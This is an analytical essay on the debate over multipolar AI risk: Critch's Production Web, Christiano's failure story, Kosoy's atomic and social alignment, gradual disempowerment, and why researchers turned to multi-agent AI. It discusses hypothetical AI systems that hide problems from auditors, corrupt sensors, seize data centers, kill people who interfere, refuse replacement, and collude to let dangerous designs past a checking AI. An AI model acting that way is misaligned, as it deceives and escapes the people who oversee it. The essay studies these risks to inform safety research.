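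Nobody in the debate believed that intent alignment would solve every problem AI might cause. Christiano agreed that AI could create or worsen many other existential risks, but he thought intent alignment was enough to prevent a disaster like the Production Web. Critch disagreed. His case had three steps:

1. Companies will work hard to make AI systems serve their users anyway, because they can't sell systems that don't.
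2. Systems that serve their users can still ruin everyone if the users are competing with one another.
3. So an additional researcher who wants to prevent extinction will do more good by working on bargaining and governance than on alignment.

### Will companies solve alignment anyway?

Critch said he would change his mind about where new researchers should go if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what they want. He did not see that happening.

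Christiano pointed out that the companies in Critch's story do try, and fail. He also thought the story contradicted Critch's November claim that companies decide when to release a system almost entirely by how reliable it is. In the Production Web, companies adopt less reliably aligned systems because those systems are more capable, and the owners eventually receive no profits.

Critch replied that companies do wait for systems to be reliable, but that the level they require is too low. They ask whether a system is reliable enough to give its owner an advantage over competitors, not whether a world full of such systems would be safe for people. This makes the first step more believable but weaker, since companies would solve only the part of alignment that affects their competitive position. Another commenter had made a similar objection to the November post, arguing that a product can pass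 a company's internal review and attract no lawsuits, yet still be misaligned enough to contribute to a catastrophe.

Shah agreed that the ordinary incentives are strong. Largely for that reason, he had put the chance of an existentially bad failure of intent alignment at only about 10% if nobody worked on the problem out of concern for the long-term future. But a 10% risk of such a failure is still a good reason to keep working on alignment. Critch's conclusion follows from strong incentives only if extra researchers would barely reduce that risk, or if the other dangers are much larger.

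Critch and Christiano agreed to leave open the question of how alignment research affects the timing of releases. Critch noted that much of the relevant information about companies' plans is confidential.

### Why would an aligned company let its shareholders die?

Kosoy said the management assistants and automated businesses in Critch's stories were not aligned with their owners. Critch asked for a specific decision that showed this, and Christiano responded with several questions about what an aligned company would do.

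Such a company would also automate everything, trade with the other companies and produce as efficiently as it could. At what point would it start using its resources against its shareholders? If the board was confused, why wouldn't the automated chief executive explain what was happening? And if oxygen was running out, why wouldn't the company work as hard to secure it as it did to secure electricity?

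Critch answered with a story in which a company's automated chief executive at first checks in regularly with the board, which corrects its course. The board notices that these meetings slow the company down and tells the system to act without them. The system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Other companies' boards do the same, and each wishes the others would stop. They fail to agree to stop, partly because antitrust law makes such agreements difficult. In Critch's view, the system is highly aligned throughout, since it is following instructions.

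Christiano called this a central example of misalignment. Alignment researchers are trying to avoid systems that keep their owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what the owners really want. A properly aligned system could act quickly and still hand over the money when its owner asked. It would also know, without consulting the board, that the board members wanted to stay alive.

The two were partly arguing about a word, but it also matters how much work a check-in takes. One reader suggested that if a small team could do it in a couple of days, Critch's picture of a slightly misaligned system made sense, but if it took a large part of the effort that went into training the system, the system was badly misaligned to begin with. If business moved a hundred times faster than it does now, a company would lose about as much from a two-day pause as it would from a 200-day pause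 today, so Critch's boards are under real pressure even if the check-in itself is easy.

Critch also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. He argued that researchers will make systems more aligned but never perfectly so, and that small shortfalls compound. For example, 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. He doubted that a nearly aligned system would correct itself until it was fully aligned.

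Like his earlier calculation about a million operations, this one treats the shortfalls as independent. It also assumes that nobody can repair them. A company can survive a million small mistakes because people notice and correct most of them. Christiano accepted that there are degrees of alignment, but he argued that letting the shareholders suffocate would be a large shortfall.

Another commenter raised a problem for Christiano's side. Companies today aim at most to increase the value of their shares, which is different from benefiting their shareholders. A chemical company's shareholders may also drink the local water. If the board tells an AI system to maximize the share price and the system does exactly that, it may poison them. An intent-aligned system would know that the board did not mean this, but a system that merely did well on the company's usual measures of success might not.

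### What does it cost to keep human values?

Critch expected companies that care only about growth to win out over companies that spend part of what they earn on people. Christiano replied that they would win very slowly. In his example, if the average person saves 99% of their income and you save 95%, your share of the economy will fall by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold.

The exact answer depends on the assumptions. Suppose that everyone earns the same return, that wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of income saved, and that there are no taxes, thefts or wars. Your wealth then grows at 0.95/0.99, or about 96%, of the economy's rate. When the economy has grown 10,000-fold, your wealth has grown by a factor of 10,000^0.96, and your share is

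10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

of what it was. This is a fall of about a third, so on these assumptions Christiano was too pessimistic. His figure is closer if people spend part of everything they own, not just of their income. If they spend 5% of it each time the economy doubles, while the average person spends 1%, the share falls to 0.58.

The same formula shows what Critch would need. It works for anything that slows growth, including spending on people, time lost in meetings and refusing to use a dangerous system:

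| Growth rate compared with the economy's | Share left after 10,000-fold growth | Wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (Christiano's example) | 0.69 | 6,900 times |
| 90% | 0.40 | 4,000 times |
| 75% | 0.10 | 1,000 times |
| 50% | 0.01 | 100 times |

If looking after people reduces growth by a few percent, Christiano is right that competition alone would hardly matter. If it cuts growth in half, people end up with a hundredth of their former share. Even then they are a hundred times richer than at the start, so they would not starve unless somebody took their property or ruined their environment. Christiano thought the most obvious dangers were of this sort, such as insecure property rights, a race to claim space, or war between blocs that save at different rates. He wanted more discussion of the treaties that could prevent them. He also noted that taxes usually move far more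 wealth from high savers to low savers than this effect moves the other way.

Critch accepted that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early years, when small advantages might determine who was in charge. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture develops that cares only about power and efficiency. It makes A more productive, but so gradually that the leaders of A and B see no reason to meet and regulate it. By the time B feels threatened, A's leaders can no longer control the subculture, and B lets a similar one grow to keep up. The misaligned parties in this story are people, since the technology does what the subculture wants.

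Christiano asked why the subculture would be more productive, since people who love their children can also invest for the future and have the same reasons to use efficient methods. Critch replied that the easiest way for these people to gain influence would be to copy the subculture or invest in it. He also cited an idea from Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, that groups with a single shared goal may coordinate better than groups with many goals. Copies of the subculture would therefore find it easy to work together as they spread.

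This did not convince Christiano, who asked Critch to imagine that the United States and China each have a widget industry. For Critch's story to work, the two industries would have to cooperate better than the two countries do, for example by sharing what they learn. But an American company that gave its secrets to Chinese competitors would lose business to one that sold its secrets instead. Competition would eliminate the companies that Critch expected to take over. Critch answered that two monopolies might still agree to charge each other less if both gained. That is true, but two companies that serve their shareholders could make the same deal, so this gives the power-seekers no special advantage.

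Christiano had the stronger argument on this point. Critch never explained what gives the subculture its first advantage, and copying can't explain it, because people copy something only once it is already ahead. The most likely explanation is that caution takes time, as it does for Critch's boards. Neither of them had data on how much time it would take.

### Would governments let it happen?

Shulman thought Critch had underestimated governments. He noted that annual output was more than $20 trillion in the United States, more than $40 trillion in the US, its NATO allies and Japan combined, and more than $14 trillion in China. He compared these figures with a world total of more than $130 trillion, but that total is adjusted for local prices and the others are not. Without that adjustment, world output was about $85 trillion, so the allies and China together produced nearly two thirds of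 it. They had an even larger share of the AI and chip industries.

Powerful governments regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were aligned well enough not to lie about an approaching catastrophe, they would warn the leaders that it would kill them too. Shulman thought a handful of these governments could then force a slowdown, and would be as motivated to do so as they are to avoid nuclear war. This might not hold if AI let tiny companies or countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could stop them.

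Critch asked for a probability and gave his own estimates. He saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race each other to give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power. Shulman granted that the US and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, but thought they probably would not. He also thought reasonably good alignment of individual systems would remove well over half of the risk.

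Another commenter tried to describe how a war could start without reckless leaders or badly misaligned AI. In this scenario, leaders hand over military decisions to systems that try to help but are bad at bargaining. The systems recommend automatic threats that they mistakenly judge to be safe. Something sets the threats off, and the war moves too fast for anyone to intervene. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems, since an AI powerful enough to be given the job should be able to forecast the risk. The commenter replied that leaders, who have trusted overconfident military advisers before, might see the systems succeed at many other tasks and wrongly assume that they were good at this one too.

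Shulman's argument works best if only a few parties have powerful AI. A later post, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, reached a similar conclusion. Its author expected researchers to succeed in making AI systems follow their owners' intentions, but worried about what the owners would do. After discussing the problem with readers, the author thought humanity could survive if a few governments controlled a handful of superintelligent systems. The number of owners matters because each one adds risk. If each owner independently has a 1% chance of starting a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one is about 95% with five owners and about 0.004% with a thousand. If the multiplicity thesis is right, the number of owners will stay small only if people deliberately limit it.

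### Christiano's own story

A week after Critch's March post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he had written a few months earlier. It also ends with people dead or powerless in an automated economy they no longer understand.

In the story, machine learning systems start to run factories, design robots and manage investments. Everyone can see that this is important, and investors are afraid of missing out. Before long nobody can judge a factory design or a war plan by reading it, so people judge the systems by results. In one early scandal, an AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. In another, defensive drones in a war game let the enemy take a city on condition that the enemy fakes the messages coming out of it to make everything look fine.

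People fix these problems by penalizing the systems whenever a fraud comes to light, and by adding more cameras, more audits and auditors of the auditors. This works for a long time. When criminals start using untraceable drones, new rules make it possible to find out who is responsible, although hardly anyone understands how the rules work. People are healthier, better educated and happier than before.

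But the systems have learned to keep problems from being reported, which they can do without preventing the problems. As machines build and maintain more of the sensors, corrupting the sensors becomes easier than keeping people safe. AI watchdogs can produce frightening warnings whether or not anything is wrong, so people stop listening. In the end, machines seize the data centers, fill the records with good news forever, and stop or kill anyone who tries to interfere.

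Much of this resembles what Critch described. Nobody can stop the process alone, because a country that shut down its automated economy would become militarily irrelevant unless its rivals did the same. Christiano listed several things that might have prevented the disaster, including making deals in advance and having a competent world government as well as learning to build aligned systems.

The two stories differ mainly in what the individual machines are trying to do. Christiano said that every machine in his story was misaligned, because each looked for plans that people would approve of in hindsight, whether or not people actually got what they wanted. He could also point to specific misaligned decisions, such as inserting security holes into sensors, whereas Critch's story mostly describes what the companies do together.

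In Christiano's story, which he did not offer as a forecast, alignment is harder, society is more competent, and the outcome is worse than he expected. The world also goes from slightly strange to unrecognizable in about three years, which he considered a bit fast. He thought a much slower change would be considerably less dangerous because people would have time to solve the problems.

Later in 2021, Christiano told Filan why such a process would be hard to reverse. If there were 10 billion people and 100 billion AI systems of human ability, people unhappy with the systems would have nobody else who could do the work as efficiently. The systems could also refuse to be replaced. He compared humanity's position to that of a very rich person who keeps giving orders to subordinates, but nothing ever happens.

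### Could aligned systems work out the cooperation themselves?

Kosoy accepted that aligning AI systems with individual users might leave some problems unsolved. Systems that serve different people could end up in a tragedy of the commons, in which each does what is best for its user and all the users suffer. Aligned systems might also have to compete with unaligned ones that were already in use. Kosoy suspected that no method could make aligned systems fully competitive in that situation, and that they would need a large head start.

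But Kosoy doubted that human researchers had to solve the first problem. If people can build a system that does what they want, they can ask it to design systems that cooperate. Existing systems would also have a reason to make themselves more cooperative if they thought there was even a small chance that the others would do so too. Shulman similarly thought that aligned systems could do research on multi-agent reinforcement learning once they were smart enough. He thought the earlier coordination problems between the people developing AI were more important.

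Christiano took much the same view in his interview with Filan. If AI speeds up history, many new dangers, including wars, may arise within a few years. He thought these would mostly be problems for a civilization run largely by AI systems, and that the task for people today was to make sure those systems looked after human interests.

This is a strong argument, but it depends on timing. A system can help to design a treaty only if it is good at bargaining before its owners rely on it in a crisis, and a commitment race could begin before it has that skill. Kosoy's second suggestion also faces the problem of choosing a fair split, since even systems that are eager to cooperate may disagree about the terms. Kosoy said that more research was needed, and called it plausible, not certain, that aligning individual systems would be enough to make them cooperate.

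### "Atomic" and "social" alignment

In a review of Critch's November post, Kosoy proposed another way to see the dispute. *Atomic* alignment is the ability to align one AI system with one user. *Social* alignment is the ability to align all AI systems taken together with society as a whole. What happens depends on whether each of them keeps up with the growing capabilities of AI:

| | Atomic alignment | Social alignment | Result |
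|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | Falls behind | – | AI serves nobody, and the future contains almost nothing that people value |
| Outcome B | Keeps up | Falls behind | AI serves a small minority, which gains absolute power, or factions go to war |
| Outcome C | Keeps up | Keeps up | AI serves humanity as a whole |

Kosoy thought that C was better than B and that B was arguably better than A, although some imaginable versions of B are worse than extinction. If that ranking is right, atomic alignment prevents the worst outcome and social alignment turns a bad outcome into a good one. Kosoy was not convinced that social alignment should be the main focus.

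The kind of social alignment people need may depend on how much more powerful expensive AI is than cheap AI. If one very expensive system can dominate the world, it has to be democratic by design or have extremely secure rules about who can use it. If ordinary people's systems are collectively as strong as those of companies and governments, each system can serve one person, but the systems have to be good at coordinating. Kosoy worried most about the case in between, with many powerful systems but far fewer of them than people. Those with money would use it to buy more power until everyone else became irrelevant. Kosoy thought that only regulation could prevent this, and compared such regulation to the state's monopoly on violence.

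In outcome B a minority has absolute power, whereas in Critch's Production Web the owners die along with everyone else. Christiano pointed out this difference and suggested that Critch was more concerned about failures in which nobody gets what they want. The difference matters for policy because a minority that expects to win has much less reason to agree to a slowdown than boards and governments that expect to die.

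### Where should the next researcher go?

Shah found Critch's and Christiano's stories plausible and very similar. Critch presented his as a failure of coordination and Christiano presented his as a failure of intent alignment, but Shah thought each story required both failures. Critch agreed with Shah that each story would stop being believable if people became much better at either coordination or alignment.

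If Shah is right, disaster requires both a serious alignment failure and a failure to coordinate in response, so showing that one is necessary doesn't make it the better problem to work on. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious alignment failure and a 50% chance that people would fail to coordinate in response. The risk of disaster is then 10%. Reducing either number by a fifth lowers the risk to 8%, so a researcher should choose whichever problem they can reduce by a larger fraction. But if, as Critch believed, badly coordinated people could also destroy themselves with well-aligned AI, solving alignment completely would still leave some risk.

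Shah guessed that technical researchers would still do slightly more good by working on intent alignment. But he thought this mattered less than which subject a person found more interesting. Critch agreed with that too. He said he was not asking Christiano or anyone else to stop working on alignment. His advice was for newcomers, because almost everyone worried about extinction was going into alignment and almost nobody into cooperation. Christiano replied that Critch's earlier claims had sounded stronger. In November Critch had written that contributions to alignment were generally unhelpful to existential safety.

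By the end, Christiano and Critch agreed that the world would be safer if people were better at making mutually beneficial deals, and that AI could make this easier or harder. Christiano thought better cooperation was a safer way to make humanity more capable than giving people bigger brains, but not as good as giving people and institutions more accurate beliefs, since almost any new ability also brings future problems closer. Critch accepted this comparison, except that some beliefs are self-fulfilling. If two countries each become convinced that the other will cheat, that belief may lead both to cheat.

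They still disagreed about technical research on cooperation. Christiano thought coordination among reasonably aligned AI systems would be much like coordination among people, so it was better to study and improve existing institutions. Critch expected new technical ideas to matter, and cited smart contracts (agreements that software carries out automatically) as an invention that had already changed how some people cooperate.

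### Superintelligences that leave humans out

In November, Critch had warned that research on cooperation could help machines to collude and exclude humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a stronger claim in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He thought that if 20 superintelligent systems with different goals shared a world with humanity, the natural result would be that they cooperated with one another but not with humans.

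He reasoned that AI systems could check each other's promises by reading each other's code, as the programs do in Tennenholtz's prisoner's dilemma. Humans can't reliably read such code or offer code of their own, so they can't take part.

Yudkowsky used this to argue against having AI systems police one another. Suppose one system designs tiny machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while another checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The designer can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets a dangerous design through. If the checker can verify the commitment, it approves the design. The two systems don't have to discuss the plan, and the designer doesn't even have to know that the checker wants paperclips.

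Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, later asked Yudkowsky on Twitter why a balance of power between widely available AI systems could not keep the world stable. Yudkowsky gave essentially the same answer, that such systems would form a natural coalition without humans.

*A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* also warns against relying on misaligned systems to side with humans against one another. A commenter objected that power-seeking systems with random goals would be rivals by nature, and that partly aligned systems might form a coalition around human interests, which the others would have to unite against. The commenter also pointed out that colonizing nations often fought each other. These conflicts rarely saved the people being colonized, however. Siam kept its independence partly because it lay between British and French territory, while most of its neighbors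 lost theirs.

AI systems may gain little by leaving humans out. If 20 systems divide the world equally, each gets 5%, and if humanity also gets an equal share, each gets about 4.8%. A system that cared even slightly about people, or thought people could do some damage in a fight, might let them keep something. Yudkowsky's argument requires systems that don't care about people at all and have nothing to fear from them.

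It also requires all 20 systems to be misaligned. If some of them truly represented people, those systems could read the code and make the promises on their owners' behalf. So Yudkowsky's argument is a reason to solve intent alignment first, because research that helps AI systems trust one another could be harmful if the systems don't serve anyone. Kosoy had made the same point in passing, writing that if atomic alignment is flawed, it may be better for AI systems to be bad at coordinating.

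### "Gradual Disempowerment"

"Gradual Disempowerment", published in January 2025, is the fullest statement of Critch's side of the argument. It argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence through many small improvements in AI, without any sudden seizure of power. Jan Kulveit and Raymond Douglas wrote it with four colleagues, including David Krueger, who had written ARCHES with Critch.

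Kulveit and colleagues started from the idea that the economy, the state and culture serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Ideas spread only if people repeat them. Voting and property law also protect people, but Kulveit and colleagues thought these protections depend more than we realize on human work being useful. They pointed to states funded by oil, which can neglect their citizens because they don't need to tax them.

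If AI systems do the work, the economy, government and culture all depend less on people, and losing influence in one area makes the losses in the others worse. A company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying for rules that favor automation. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. AI-written media can persuade people that all this is normal or even good. People may notice what is happening and still be unable to stop it, because the institutions they would use to object no longer need them.

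The Production Web had no answer to Christiano's question about shareholders, and this provides one. The savings calculation assumes that people keep what they own. Kulveit and colleagues argued that they might not, because property rights depend on governments, and governments might no longer depend on people. A state that took half of everyone's wealth just once would do more damage than the difference between saving 95% and saving 99% during a 10,000-fold expansion.

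Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, replied on LessWrong that he remained skeptical. He did not see how the process would run to completion if developers could align individual systems without much extra cost, and he referred readers to what Kosoy and Christiano had told Critch four years earlier. Greenblatt was more worried that some people would use AI to seize power from everyone else, which is Kosoy's Outcome B, and he thought this needed substantially different countermeasures.

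Kulveit responded to objections of this kind in a February 2025 post, "Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches". He complained that critics kept moving the hard part of the problem elsewhere. They said the state would redistribute wealth when asked how people would keep control of the economy, but relied on culture or citizens' economic power when asked the same about the state. Another common response was to leave the problem to future AI systems.

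The complaint is a fair criticism of anyone who relies on each institution to rescue the others, but it doesn't fully answer Greenblatt. In his scenario, people have aligned systems to advise them while they still have votes, money and armies, so they can see the danger coming and act before their position weakens. Kulveit and colleagues need to explain why people wouldn't do so. Their best explanation is the one Critch gave in 2021, that each country or company fears falling behind if it acts alone.

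Economists have taken up part of the question. In "Capital in the 22nd Century", published in December 2025, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argued that if machines can replace workers completely, wealth will become extremely concentrated among those who start with the most capital and invest it best. They proposed steep taxes on capital, which countries would have to coordinate to stop capital from moving abroad. On this view, most people could lose their influence even if AI is aligned, and preventing this would require an agreement between governments.

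Other people think the AI systems would reach such an agreement for us. In *AI 2027*, a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, American and Chinese superintelligences jointly design a successor whose main purpose is to enforce a treaty between the two countries. A LessWrong commenter cited this as evidence that properly aligned systems would coordinate easily. But in the forecast the systems that make the deal are misaligned, and their successor eventually kills almost everyone. Binding agreements between AI systems can protect people or exclude them, depending on whom the systems serve.

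### What is still in dispute

Late in 2026, almost nobody in this debate denies that badly aligned AI and badly coordinated people make each other more dangerous. The remaining disagreements are narrower:

- **How much does it cost to stay answerable to people?** Christiano's side expects an aligned company to grow nearly as fast as one that ignores human interests. Critch's side expects it to fall behind in the early years, when this matters most. Researchers could compare similar companies that keep and drop human approval of their AI systems' decisions.
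- **Will companies align their systems deeply or only well enough to sell them?** Critch's advice to newcomers depends heavily on commercial incentives. If those incentives produce systems that behave well only where customers are looking, alignment is more neglected than he thought.
- **Will aligned systems be good at bargaining in time?** Kosoy and Shulman would leave much of the research to them. This fails if owners give systems the power to make binding threats before anyone has tested how they handle conflict.
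- **Would governments act on a clear warning?** Shulman expected the fear of death to be enough. Critch thought the changes might be too gradual to set off an alarm, and that each government would wait for the others.
- **Would people keep their property and their votes if nobody needed their work?** Christiano's calculation assumes that they would at least keep their property. Kulveit and colleagues doubt it, and the oil states are only a partial guide, because even they still need human soldiers and officials.

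## What prompted the shift

Critch, Clifton, Dafoe, Drexler and Christiano disagreed about much, but between early 2019 and the end of 2020 all of them published work on a world with many powerful AI systems. Several explanations are plausible. Researchers may have stopped expecting a sudden take-off, or may have been impressed by AI systems that learned in groups. Political scientists had begun working with an AI lab, and a community worried about suffering had begun studying conflict between AI systems. The debate about unfair algorithms had made it harder to write as if AI served one person. Companies also seemed likely to fund the older research anyway.

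The evidence consists of dates, reference lists and the reasons the authors gave. These stated reasons are the most direct evidence, but people tend to explain themselves after the fact, while making a case for their work. Dates can at least rule out some causes.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The Foundational Research Institute, forerunner of the Center on Long-Term Risk, starts publishing on compromise and conflict |
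| January 2017 | Critch releases his theorem on principals with different beliefs |
| February 2017 | Leibo and colleagues release Gathering and Wolfpack |
| February 2018 | Christiano publishes an essay predicting a slow take-off |
| January 2019 | Drexler's report appears, and DeepMind announces AlphaStar's victories at StarCraft II |
| February–March 2019 | Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe structural risk, and Christiano publishes *What failure looks like* |
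| April 2019 | OpenAI Five beats the world champions at Dota 2 |
| August 2019 | Dafoe and colleagues finish a first draft, and Kokotajlo describes commitment races |
| September 2019 | OpenAI publishes its hide-and-seek experiment |
| January 2020 | Clifton's agenda appears |
| May 2020 | Critch and Krueger release ARCHES |

### Companies would pay for alignment

Critch's motive is the best documented. In his November 2020 post, Critch attributed "around 50%" of his motivation for writing it to the concern that progress on single/single alignment would not be enough for existential safety. He compared this with a worry he had in 2011. A presentation by the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng had convinced him, after some months of reflection, that deep learning would probably take off. Unlike Ng, he thought this would require a lot of alignment work, and he went on to co-found the Center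 for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. By 2020 he expected alignment to take off too, but many alignment researchers were telling him it was too soon to think about the next problem, just as AI researchers had once said it was too soon to think about alignment.

In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Critch said he expected alignment to take off because it would make money. He saw no chance that Uber, Google or Amazon would release products without thinking about whether they were robust. He counted Netflix's contest to improve its movie recommendations as an alignment problem. He argued that academics had neglected such problems while AI earned little, but that this was changing. He thought transparency would become profitable later. Companies were not yet advertising for transparency engineers, so he suggested that anyone who wanted an exciting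 career should get in early. He expected the market to keep neglecting problems that were "both hard and not profitable", such as getting AI systems with different owners to cooperate across national borders.

Recent events supported him. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had trained agents using people's comparisons of the agents' behavior, and in September 2020 OpenAI reported using the same approach to make language models write better summaries.

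The commercial argument explains the timing of the November post well, but not how Critch came to the subject. His theorem dates from January 2017, and he started using the single/multi terms in a course he taught at Berkeley in 2018, because he noticed students confusing different scenarios. When Filan (2020) asked about the theorem on AXRP, a podcast of interviews with AI safety researchers, Critch said he cared about it because sharing control of a powerful technology is fairer, and because people who can share something don't have to fight over it. Neither reason depends on what companies fund. He was speaking almost four years after the theorem, but he had already presented shared control as a way for nations to avoid a race in his 2017 paper, so his memory is probably accurate.

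The commercial argument therefore seems to be why Critch advised other researchers to work on something that already interested him. It explains his shift better than anyone else's, since Clifton and Drexler gave quite different reasons. His later career fits his account. In October 2024 he said he had gone to work on AI for healthcare because he still feared an economy that didn't need people, and the healthcare industry's business is keeping people well.

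### The debate about fairness and accountability

While Critch was writing ARCHES, computer scientists were arguing about the harm their work could do. In 2018 Brent Hecht and colleagues at the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the main professional society for computing, proposed that peer reviewers require authors to discuss the negative effects of their research as well as the benefits. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began asking authors for broader impact statements.

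Critch read Hecht's proposal aloud near the start of the Future of Life Institute interview. Critch and Krueger also quoted it at length and followed it, discussing possible side effects for each of their 29 research directions. Critch thought the change made it easier to talk about extinction too. He guessed that at least 30% of the researchers he talked to at conferences now acknowledged the risk in some way, compared with roughly none six years earlier. That estimate included people who thought AI would inevitably replace humanity and that nothing could be done about it. He noted that it also counted only people polite enough to discuss the subject with him. He urged people worried about extinction not to get angry with colleagues who worried about unfair loan decisions, because both groups faced the same habit of describing research only by its benefits.

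The debate also influenced the content of his work. Critch defined ethics in the interview as principles for getting many agents to work together without messing things up for each other, which nearly describes multi/multi delegation. ARCHES cites technical papers on fairness from 2012 and 2016 and a 2014 workshop on fairness and accountability. In the AXRP interview, Critch told Filan that this research really appealed to him and that he hoped the people doing it would start thinking about what happens when an AI system's owners hold different beliefs.

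Fairness research usually asks how one system treats several groups of people. It can explain why Critch wanted to include more humans, but not why he wanted to include more AI systems. It also has little to do with Drexler's work or with Clifton's agenda, which is about threats and bargaining. When Critch called shared control fair, he was thinking of who gets a say over powerful technology, an idea he could have had without the debate about biased algorithms. There is good evidence that the debate made ARCHES easier to publish, but only weak evidence that it gave Critch the idea.

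### AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and hide-and-seek

Some of the best-known AI results of 2019 came from systems that learned by playing with and against one another. DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a league of agents that competed at StarCraft II, a game of war and resource management, and it beat two professional players 5–0 each. OpenAI Five controlled a team of five characters in Dota 2. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, which ran for hundreds of millions of rounds, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away. Nobody had programmed these strategies, which developed as each side adapted to the other's improvements.

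These results can't have prompted all of the research on many AI systems, because some of it was already under way. The hide-and-seek experiment appeared after the first draft of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. AlphaStar's victories became public in the same month as Drexler's report, which had taken years to write. Critch's theorem came two years before either result.

The reference lists also provide little support for this account. ARCHES cites neither OpenAI Five nor the hide-and-seek work. It does cite less famous research, including the experiments by Leibo and colleagues and papers by Jakob Foerster and colleagues on agents that learn to communicate and agents that anticipate how their opponents will learn. In the November post, Critch used a different game-playing system, DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go without human data, to argue that regulators should pay attention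 to private computing power as well as private data. He also expected multi-agent learning to keep growing because it gives learning systems a supply of new challenges, as the hide-and-seek work had shown. But he doubted that the field would become more civic-minded by itself.

Multi-agent learning mattered more to Dafoe's co-authors, who worked in the field. Dafoe and colleagues described themselves as "especially impressed by and immersed in the achievements of deep learning" and of reinforcement learning. In March 2019, Leibo, Hughes, Graepel and Marc Lanctot published what they called a manifesto for multi-agent intelligence research, arguing that competition and cooperation among agents could drive innovation. Leibo, Hughes and Graepel then helped write the cooperative AI agenda.

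AlphaStar and similar systems only partly explain the shift, even for these researchers. In all three games, one side wins what the other loses, and only teammates with a shared goal cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues thought the field had spent too much effort on games of that kind. The game results probably persuaded them that the methods were powerful enough to try on harder social problems. But the idea that those problems mattered didn't come from these results, because Leibo and colleagues had been studying social dilemmas since at least 2017.

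### Oxford and DeepMind

Dafoe is the most likely person to have connected multi-agent learning to the larger question. Before turning to AI, he studied the causes of war, including how leaders' concern for their reputation can lead them to fight. He directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, and he was writing about structural risk with Zwetsloot only months before the first draft of the cooperative AI paper.

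In his September 2020 essay "AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact", Dafoe wrote that many people who cared about the long-term future had come to AI governance by thinking about a single superintelligent agent. He recommended adding other perspectives, including one that pictured a diverse "ecology" of AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations. His examples were Hanson's emulated minds and Drexler's AI services. Authors in this group rarely credited one another so openly with a picture of the future. The essay shows that by 2020 Dafoe saw Drexler's work as part of the case for looking beyond a single agent, but it doesn't show that he got the idea from Drexler.

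The collaboration was unusual at the time. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch complained that almost no technical researchers both worried about extinction and studied group behavior. He praised the cooperative AI paper as a rare crossover and noted that Leibo did not belong to DeepMind's safety team. So cooperative AI at DeepMind began with people who already studied groups of agents, rather than with alignment researchers changing their minds. Those people then met a political scientist who could tell them why their work mattered for world affairs.

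This account is well supported for one important paper. Its first draft predates the coronavirus, so the pandemic can't have inspired its focus on global cooperation, and its long example about COVID-19 must have been a later addition. But neither Critch's theorem nor Clifton's agenda depended on a partnership between Oxford and DeepMind. Dafoe did give editorial feedback on ARCHES, according to its acknowledgements, but Critch had already been working on shared control for years.

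### Suffering and threats

Clifton explained his reasons in a preface to his agenda, posted in December 2019. He connected the agenda to his organization's aim of preventing vast suffering, which might come about through malice, accident or conflict. He called conflict one of the most important and neglected of these causes, and singled out threats by powerful AI systems, or by people using them, against things that altruistic people value.

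An AI system that wipes out humanity by accident has no particular reason to create suffering, but one trying to extract a concession does, because a threat works by being terrible for its target. If some threats are carried out, people who want to prevent suffering should care a great deal about how AI systems bargain, even if they think war between such systems is fairly unlikely.

Clifton's organization had held similar views for years. In 2013, Brian Tomasik was writing for the Foundational Research Institute about gains from compromise and international cooperation in AI. Baumann proposed surrogate goals in 2017. This work predates the multi-agent results of 2019 and explains why Clifton's agenda centers on threats and commitment.

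Concern about suffering explains little about Critch's shift. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, he said he also cared about the risk of a future full of suffering AI systems, but he deliberately used "existential risk" only for extinction. He wanted people to work together on large risks without first agreeing on which outcomes were worse than extinction. ARCHES does not cite Clifton's agenda, which had come out four months earlier.

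The suffering-focused community produced one of the main agendas, and its arguments for studying conflict could also persuade people who did not share its priorities. Caspar Oesterheld had once worked at the Foundational Research Institute and was at Carnegie Mellon University by the time Filan (2023) interviewed him. Filan introduced the interview by asking listeners to imagine governments that use AI to manage their militaries, and said it would be valuable for such systems to "minimize pointless conflict", a goal listeners could support without any special view about suffering.

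### Expecting a slower take-off

A change in expectations about take-off seems to be the deepest cause, since a sudden take-off would leave only one system that mattered. The timing fits fairly well. In February 2018 Christiano argued in "Takeoff speeds" that the world economy would probably double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. That would still be a huge change, but governments and rival companies could see it coming. Many alignment researchers found the essay persuasive, and Christiano's stories of 2019 and 2021 are set in that sort of world.

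Drexler's own account is close to this explanation but not identical. In the preface to *Reframing Superintelligence*, he attributed the report to a growing gap between models that equated advanced AI with powerful agents and the AI people were building, in which agency was optional. His doubts about a sudden, self-improving agent came from his response to how AI research worked.

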